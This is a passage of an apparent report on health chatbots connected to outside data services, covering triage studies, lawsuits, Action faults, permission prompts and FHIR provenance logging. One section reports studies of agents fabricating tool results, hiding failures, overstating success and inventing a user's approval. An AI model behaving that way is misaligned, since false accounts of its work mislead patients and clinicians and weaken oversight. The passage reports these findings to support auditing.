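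Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined this objection by giving the study's cases to six other models. They could not test ChatGPT Health itself, which was unavailable in their region. For the asthma and ketoacidosis cases, the measured rate of under-triage depended greatly on the format:

| How the message was written | How the model answered | Under-triaged |
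|---|---|---|
| Original wording | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17 per cent |
| Original wording, without the answer instructions | Free text | 35 per cent |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | Free text | 50 per cent |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | One letter only | 21 per cent |

The free-text answers scored as failures for the patient-style messages were less alarming than the 50 per cent figure makes them seem. All advised same-day care, often with a condition attached, such as going to the emergency department if a glucose reading was high. The scoring method recorded this advice as C, a doctor within 24–48 hours. A physician on the team also doubted that the emergency department was the only defensible answer for the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences.

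The critique considerably weakens the 52 per cent figure, but it does not explain all of the failures. With the original wording and answer format, the six models recommended the emergency department in all 12 runs of the asthma case that included measurements. ChatGPT Health failed to do so in 13 of 16 runs. The format was the same, so the difference probably lies in the product or its model, which the study's log lists as a small version of GPT-5.

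The study did not directly examine connected data, but it did compare messages with and without measurements. Among cases with a single correct answer, accuracy was 78 per cent with measurements and 55 per cent without. Much of the gain came from patients who could safely stay at home. ChatGPT Health unnecessarily sent 95 per cent of them to a doctor or hospital when it lacked measurements, compared with 34 per cent when it had them. A connection that reliably delivered the same measurements could have a similar benefit.

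In the ketoacidosis case, however, ChatGPT Health made mistakes only when it had the laboratory results. In one answer, it told the patient that her potassium and creatinine were "currently okay, which is reassuring", even though other results in the same message met the criteria for an emergency. This was only one scenario, so the pattern may be due to chance. But a connected record could plausibly mislead a chatbot in this way, because records usually contain many normal results alongside the one that matters.

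Adding laboratory results also affected whether ChatGPT Health showed its crisis message, which directs people to help. The researchers tested seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts. In one, the message appeared in all 16 responses without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with them. In another, it appeared more often with the results, and in four it never appeared. The message was therefore an unreliable safeguard, but medical data didn't consistently suppress it.

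Halamka and Cerrato report in *Can Patients Trust Chatbots to Manage and Interpret Their Medical Data?*, a column for Mayo Clinic Platform, that there is virtually no independent research on many of the other new health chatbots.

### Lawsuits over medical advice

The best-known allegation of physical harm also appears to involve no connected data source. On 22 July 2026, Scott Winters, a former pastor, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. According to Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* (2026), he described his dizzy spells to ChatGPT in June 2025, typed in his blood pressure readings, and had also uploaded X-rays and laboratory results. He was using GPT-4o, about six months before ChatGPT Health existed.

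The complaint alleges that ChatGPT diagnosed him with a nervous system disorder, encouraged him to stay in his recliner, and discouraged him from seeking care. On 13 July 2025 he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block arteries in the lungs. His doctors reportedly attributed the clots to immobility and thought smaller clots might have caused his earlier dizziness.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care. SiliconANGLE reports that he also said it is an oversimplification to treat a chatbot as the sole explanation for someone's medical decisions. Winters also asked the court to halt Health in ChatGPT until independent auditors verify that it is safe. OpenAI launched the product the next day.

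If the allegations are true, ChatGPT misinterpreted the information and advised him badly, and receiving the same readings automatically would not have corrected that. A wearable might have added a heart rate that he did not think to type in, but Fowler's test gives little reason to assume that ChatGPT would have used it well.

Two other suits from 2026 concern ChatGPT's advice. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports that a college student's family blames his fatal overdose on advice about mixing substances. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) covers a man who had sought help with his mental health. As with the Winters complaint, no court has yet tested these allegations.

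### When the connection fails

Reports about Actions themselves come mainly from the developers who build them. In a 2026 post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response*, a developer reports that a custom GPT stopped using an Action's reply when the user sent the next message. The developer could reproduce the fault after OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6.

Suppose this happened to the diabetes chatbot. It fetches a glucose reading of 104 and falling, and recommends a snack before the walk. The user then asks, "What if I run instead?" If the model calls the service again, the fault does little harm and may help, because the new reading will be more recent. If it answers without a new call, it may give general advice on running that ignores the falling glucose. The user would reasonably assume the chatbot still had the number it quoted a minute earlier.

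Developers have reported other faults too. In September 2025 one reported that POST requests, which might book an appointment or request a prescription, had failed silently after OpenAI introduced GPT-5. Others have described requests that never reached their server, and an Action that would not run because the button to confirm it had disappeared. In a health chatbot, these faults would leave different traces:

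| Fault | What the service's log would contain | What the user might see |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't make the call | Nothing | A fluent answer from general knowledge |
| The request fails on the way | Nothing | An error, or a false confirmation |
| The model doesn't reuse the reply | One successful call | A second answer that ignores the first reading |

The third fault is the hardest to detect on the service's side because the service's log looks normal. A creator could test for it by setting up an account with a known, unusual reading, then asking two linked questions after each model update and checking whether the second answer still reflects that reading. This would catch a fault that happens every time but could easily miss an occasional one.

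These posts are weak evidence about how common the faults are. A mistake in a developer's own server can look like a fault in ChatGPT, and developers whose Actions work have little reason to post. None of the faults described here involved a known health chatbot. But the posts make it plausible that a chatbot could pass its creator's tests and fail two months later without any change to its schema.

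Connections between AI products and other services have also exposed data through ordinary security failures. In June 2025 Asana, which makes project-management software, disclosed that a bug in its MCP server could have let some customers see other customers' data. That August, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens from Drift, an AI chat product for company websites, to copy data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. Neither incident involved a health chatbot or depended on prompt injection. A service that holds tokens for thousands of patients' hospital accounts would be vulnerable to the same kinds of failure, even if its model were trained to resist prompt injection.

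Healthy Chef is still the closest documented case for health chatbots with Actions. However, its creator had set up the transfer to the advertising service, so it was not a break-in.

### Tracing harm to a tool call

A single well-documented case is enough to show that a failure can happen. Healthy Chef sent the details, and Fowler got both an F and a B from the same data. Estimating how often such failures happen also requires knowing how many comparable calls went well, and only the platform or the outside service is likely to have that count.

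The cases that become public are also unrepresentative. A near-fatal illness can lead to a lawsuit, and an absurd grade can prompt a column, but a chatbot that uses last year's cholesterol result without telling the user will probably attract no attention. According to Fowler, OpenAI says that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. If one in a million of them came to serious harm, that would be about 230 people a week. The real rate could be far lower or somewhat higher, and a handful of lawsuits would be consistent with either. Most of those people were using ChatGPT without connected records, so even a known rate for all of them would not establish the risk from tool calls.

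None of the tests, lawsuits or incidents described here traces a patient's injury to a tool call. To trace one, an investigator would need the request, the service's reply, the chatbot's answer and an account of what the patient did next. They would also have to judge whether the patient would have done the same without the chatbot. According to the complaint, Winters's doctors knew about ChatGPT because he told them. His lawyers also had access to the conversations.

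An injury caused by a bad API call could easily go unrecognised. Suppose a diabetes chatbot relies on a 45-minute-old glucose reading, and the user goes for a walk without eating and collapses. The emergency doctor would find low glucose, a common complication of taking insulin, and would have little reason to ask what data a chatbot had fetched.

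## Whether users, clinicians and auditors can check a call

Even a doctor who did ask what a chatbot had fetched would struggle to find out, because no single party normally sees the whole exchange. This table covers a custom GPT like the diabetes chatbot, with an outside company running the service behind its Action:

| Who | The request | The reply | Data the service held but did not return | The final answer |
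|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Sometimes, in an approval prompt | Only what the answer repeats | Only through the service's own app or website | Yes |
| Chatbot creator | Only if the creator runs the service | Only if the creator runs the service | Only if the creator runs the service | No |
| Platform | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outside service | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Clinician | Only if the patient can show it | Only if the patient can show it | Only if it is also in the patient's chart | If the patient shows it |
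| Regulator | By obtaining records | By obtaining records | By obtaining the service's records | By obtaining the platform's records |

Checking an answer means finding out whether the chatbot made the call, whether the API's reply was correct, and whether the answer followed from that reply. The sensor company's log can show whether a request arrived. Only another measurement, such as a finger-prick test, can show whether the reading was right. Checking whether the answer followed from the reply requires comparing the two, and OpenAI is the only party in the table that routinely holds both.

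OpenAI monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever the released model uses tools, according to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. But that monitoring is meant to catch misconduct by the model, so it would presumably not flag an honest answer based on a wrong glucose reading.

### What users and creators believe

Users often guess wrongly about where their data goes. For *Privacy Perceptions of Custom GPTs by Users and Creators* (2025), Ma, Maidhof and colleagues interviewed 23 people in June and July 2024. Nine had built GPTs for the public, eight had some experience of building them or similar apps, and six had only used them.

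Seven of the 23 participants believed that creators could collect conversations even from GPTs without Actions, although OpenAI does not allow this. Several people who had built GPTs knew that creators could not, because they had never been able to see a conversation. Twelve participants expected outside parties to collect data when a GPT used an Action, but most were unsure what data. One doctoral researcher assumed that a scholarly GPT would send only an article's title and summary, even if he had typed in his name by accident. That may be true of a narrow schema, but when Carrillo and colleagues tested a field meant for the user's text, their server received the whole prompt.

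Three participants feared that creators or outside companies could obtain their passwords through a GPT's login. OAuth is designed to prevent this by having users enter their passwords on the service's own page.

Fifteen participants described leaving sensitive details out of their messages, the most common form of self-protection. This works whatever the schema requests, but a health chatbot can't take account of a drug the user leaves out. Seven participants deleted their conversations afterwards, which would not remove a copy held by an outside service. After asking about medical conditions, one woman introduced unrelated topics to make the conversation harder to trace to her, but this would not help with a request already sent.

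Five participants watched which Actions a GPT requested and preferred to approve them one at a time. One closed a GPT that requested a connection to an outside website for a simple task. Checking these requests is probably the most useful habit in the study, because it can stop data from being sent. Another participant, a student, chose GPTs by their reviews and conversation counts, but these did not correspond to accuracy in the audit of medical GPTs.

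The interviews with creators also help explain the poor privacy policies found in the audits. One creator had copied the standard policy of a plugin that he used to make money from his GPTs. Another didn't learn that he needed a policy until he was building his GPT, and had ChatGPT write it.

Ma and colleagues excluded applicants who failed a basic knowledge test about GPTs, so their participants probably understood GPTs better than most patients do. The interviews were also not specifically about health. The counts show which beliefs exist, but 23 volunteers are too few to establish how common each one is.

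### Whether people read permission prompts

At the time of the interviews, when a GPT tried to call an Action, the user could choose "Allow", "Always Allow" or "Decline". A user who chooses "Always Allow" gives up the best chance to see later requests. ChatGPT's newer health product approves low-risk actions by default.

The best figures on how people treat permission prompts come from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts in the company's coding tool. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so this does not prove that users are careless. Users also reject 39 per cent of the plans the tool presents for approval, which suggests that they look harder when there is something substantial to judge.

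People also seem to miss more as prompts repeat. In the experiment with hidden dangerous commands, the paid testers caught about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 per cent), and the testers caught only six of those it missed.

Anthropic used these results to justify asking its users less often, and the testers were not working on their own projects. Someone checking her own glucose has more at stake and may see only one or two prompts. However, a destructive command alarms a programmer who reads it, while a drug name in a notes field looks like a normal part of asking for advice. An automated check might miss the drug name for the same reason.

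Prompts might work better if they showed what a request adds to earlier ones. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) presents a design that links requests and shows their cumulative consequences. In the diabetes chatbot, the prompt could tell the user that the sensor company already has her insulin dose and is about to learn that she takes a beta blocker.

Asking users to write their own rules in advance looks less promising. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes a comparison by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Their own rules blocked less overreach than approving each action or leaving the review to a model.

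### Whether clinicians check the sources

Clinicians are better able than users to recognise an implausible potassium level, but checking takes time. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI drafts for 24 cases. They rated the drafts 4.86 on a ten-point scale where 5 was their own usual standard, and changed about 8 per cent of the content. Yet the drafts saved them no time, because the physicians were accountable for the reports and had to verify everything.

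If full checking takes up all the time saved, a hospital that bought the software to save time has a reason to accept less checking. The physicians found no safety-critical problems in the drafts, so the study cannot show how often they would have caught one.

Showing the source data beside the text should make checking faster. The system in *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) does this for every summary, and the physicians in the other study said that pairing charts with text helped them find information. But a link to a source helps only if the clinician opens it, and it won't show an allergy that the software never retrieved.

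Neither result shows how often clinicians open a cited chart entry, or how often they accept a wrong summary. Wrong summaries are a concern because people using other kinds of computer aids sometimes follow wrong advice they would have rejected on their own, a tendency called automation bias. Researchers could measure it here by giving clinicians summaries in which a few values differ from the cited entries, then recording who opens the entries and who approves the incorrect summaries.

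### Claims about calls that never happened

A model can report the result of a call it never made. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 agents on simulated tools, including ones for patient records, drug interactions and appointments. Depending on the model, agents reported tool results without making any call in 0 to 42.5 per cent of runs.

The main cause was a flaw in how the surrounding program handled the model's text. The model was supposed to write a request, wait for the program to run it, and then answer from the result. Some models wrote the request and the final answer together, and the program accepted the answer without running the request. Most of the models were also old, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. These rates therefore don't apply to ChatGPT today, but they show that both the software and the reader can fail to detect a fabricated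 result.

Human reviewers missed some of these fabrications. In 8 of the 85 runs that Gurram could check against the tools' data, at least two of the three reviewers accepted a plausible answer from an agent that had not called any tools. The reviewers had a description of the task but not the correct values, much like a patient reading a chatbot's answer.

Automated reviewers that lacked the tools' data also did badly. In some runs, Gurram changed one detail in the first call, such as the patient's ID. Measured against the correct tool results, the error rate rose from 52.4 to 74.5 per cent. When a panel of three language models compared each answer with a description of the task instead, the measured increase was only 2.5 percentage points. An auditor who reads only final answers could therefore miss most of the errors caused by a wrong-patient call.

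*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that hid failures from their users and claimed to have completed operations they had not performed. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports average rates of covert actions, a broader category than such false claims, of 5.12 per cent for OpenAI's o3 and 2.46 per cent for GPT-5. Both figures come from tests designed to reveal deception, so they do not measure how often it occurs in ordinary use.

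The 2026 figures are lower, though they come from coding and training tasks and not from health chatbots:

| Source | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, training episodes | A final report that clearly contradicted what the model did | 0.59 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.18 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1 |
| Transluce, public coding sessions | Severe overstatement of success | 1.8 per cent of 4,788 sessions |
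| Transluce, its own coding sessions | Severe overstatement of success | 0.1 per cent of 3,627 sessions |

The first row comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and compares the models on shared training tasks. Its classifier flagged only clear cases, so the true rates are probably higher. The other rows come from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which also counts excessive certainty and hidden errors. Even at 0.18 per cent, a million answers would include 1,800 false reports.

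A chatbot's confident tone does not show that its account is true. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) documents a session in which Claude Fable 5 reported accurate figures from result files but invented an account of what another file did. The model admitted to making statements up "to sound complete" only after the author had challenged it and checked the documents. Asking a health chatbot whether it consulted a sensor may sometimes produce a correction, but its reply cannot replace a log of the call.

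Developers could at least tell models what to do when a call fails. Sethi and colleagues examined the standard instructions in nine frameworks for building agents and found that none specified this.

### What a useful record contains

A provenance record is a log entry showing which source the chatbot queried, when, what it requested and what it received. FHIR, the standard format for patient records, has two resources that together can hold most of this. An AuditEvent records an event such as a data request, including who was involved, when it happened and whether it succeeded. A Provenance resource records where a piece of information came from, including who or what produced it and which sources they used.

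When software requests a laboratory result, the hospital's record system would typically create the AuditEvent. If the software then writes a summary, it would create the Provenance resource for that summary. The glucose service in the diabetes example is not a hospital, but it could use the same structure:

| What the record should show | Diabetes example | Where FHIR puts it |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | The diabetes chatbot, for user 4417 | AuditEvent, agent |
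| When | 5 December 2026, 14:12 | AuditEvent, recorded |
| What the chatbot sent | Walking, 40 minutes, 4 units of insulin, a beta blocker | AuditEvent, entity query |
| Whether the call succeeded | Yes | AuditEvent, outcome |
| What came back | 104 mg/dL and falling, measured at 14:10, with advice to eat 15 g of carbohydrate | An Observation for the reading, plus a saved copy of the advice |
| What the chatbot produced | Advice to eat half a banana before the walk | Provenance, target |
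| What it used | The reading from 14:10 and the service's advice | Provenance, entity |
| What wrote the answer | The model and its version | Provenance, agent |

With this record, an investigator could confirm that the chatbot made the call and that the 15 grams came from the service and the banana from the model. Suppose the user asks at 14:55 whether she can run instead, and the chatbot answers without a new call. There would be no second AuditEvent, and the new answer's Provenance should either point to the 14:10 reading or list no reading. An investigator could not detect this silent failure from the service's log alone.

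The record also has to preserve what the chatbot received. An AuditEvent usually points to data instead of containing a copy, and the sensor company might later correct the reading. The record should therefore point to a fixed version of the reading or include the value itself.

The platform, not the model, should write the record of each call, because the model could invent entries. In one case Anthropic found, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and Claude Fable 5.1 supplied a quotation the user had never written. Such cases were very rare, but they show why the platform should record approval from the user's button press, not from the model's account of it.

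Separate logs at the platform and the service would make tampering and lost requests easier to detect. Gurram also mentions signed receipts, which let software check whether a tool call that an answer relies on happened. A signature can show that nobody altered the sensor company's reply after it was signed, but the reading itself may still be wrong.

### The limits of a log

A detailed log creates another copy of sensitive data. The example contains an insulin dose, a class of drug and the time someone planned to go for a walk. The platform could instead store a hash, a short code calculated from the data and used to check it later. But a plain hash of a glucose value offers little protection, because a computer can try all of the few hundred plausible values. Adding a key to the calculation would prevent this, as long as the key stays secret.

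Deleting logs quickly would protect privacy but could destroy evidence. Scott Winters sued OpenAI more than a year after his embolism, so if the platform had deleted its logs after 30 days, neither side could have used them. Keeping logs longer, with strict limits on access, seems reasonable for calls that influence treatment, while the log of a drug label search may not need to stay linked to the user.

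A log that records every call correctly can also contain a false reading, such as the 58 mg/dL from a glucose sensor that its wearer was lying on. The log may show that the service returned 58 and that the chatbot repeated it accurately. Her doctor could see from the log why she took sugar, but not that she didn't need it.

Few users are likely to open a full log, given how they treat permission prompts. The chatbot's answer should therefore include the essentials, such as "104 mg/dL at 14:10, from your glucose sensor". Software can copy these details directly from the record. Users who want more could open the full request and reply.

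Users of Health in ChatGPT can browse their synced records and check when a connection last synced. They can compare an answer with those records, but the product's help page doesn't describe a way to see which records ChatGPT used for it.

Software can read every log entry, but this is only useful if its checks are good. Gurram tested a simple monitor that took about 7 millionths of a second per run. It reduced wrong answers mainly by withholding answers, and it did no better than withholding the same number at random.

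### Utah's staged review

A pilot in Utah lets Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions, with physicians checking its decisions less closely over time. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars the AI from issuing new prescriptions, handling controlled drugs or changing treatment plans. Accounts of the review differ. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes 250 checks for each class of drug, followed by a random sample of about 10 per cent.

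The difference matters for less common drugs. If the 250 checks cover all drugs together, most may be for common blood pressure tablets, and physicians may check very few renewals of a rarer drug before the AI works alone.

Reviewing every early decision can prevent harm that later review could only limit. The Utah pilot also gives outsiders access they lack with a custom GPT. According to PYMNTS's *Utah Tests Allowing AI to OK Prescription Refills Without Physician Signoff*, the system logs every decision, and health systems and regulators can review the log.

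Even so, the early stage can easily miss uncommon errors. If 1 renewal in 250 is wrong, there is a 37 per cent chance that the first 250 contain no error at all. Random sampling has a similar weakness. Suppose that an AI issues 5,000 renewals, 10 of them are dangerous, and physicians review a tenth of the total:

```text
chance that the sample contains none of the 10:       0.90^10 ≈ 35 per cent
chance of catching none if physicians spot only half:  0.95^10 ≈ 60 per cent
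```

Sampling may also be slow to reveal a sudden fault, such as a pharmacy connection that stops sending allergy records after an update. Reviewers could add every case with missing data or an unusual dose to the random sample, and temporarily return to checking every decision after a major change. A sample of issued prescriptions would also miss patients whom the AI wrongly turned away.

More reviewing would not help if the physicians saw only the data the AI used. If the allergy list is incomplete, the renewal may look correct to them too. For some cases, reviewers therefore need to contact the patient or check another record. With the diabetes chatbot, they could ask a sample of users for a finger-prick reading taken at the time of the call, and compare it with the number the chatbot used.
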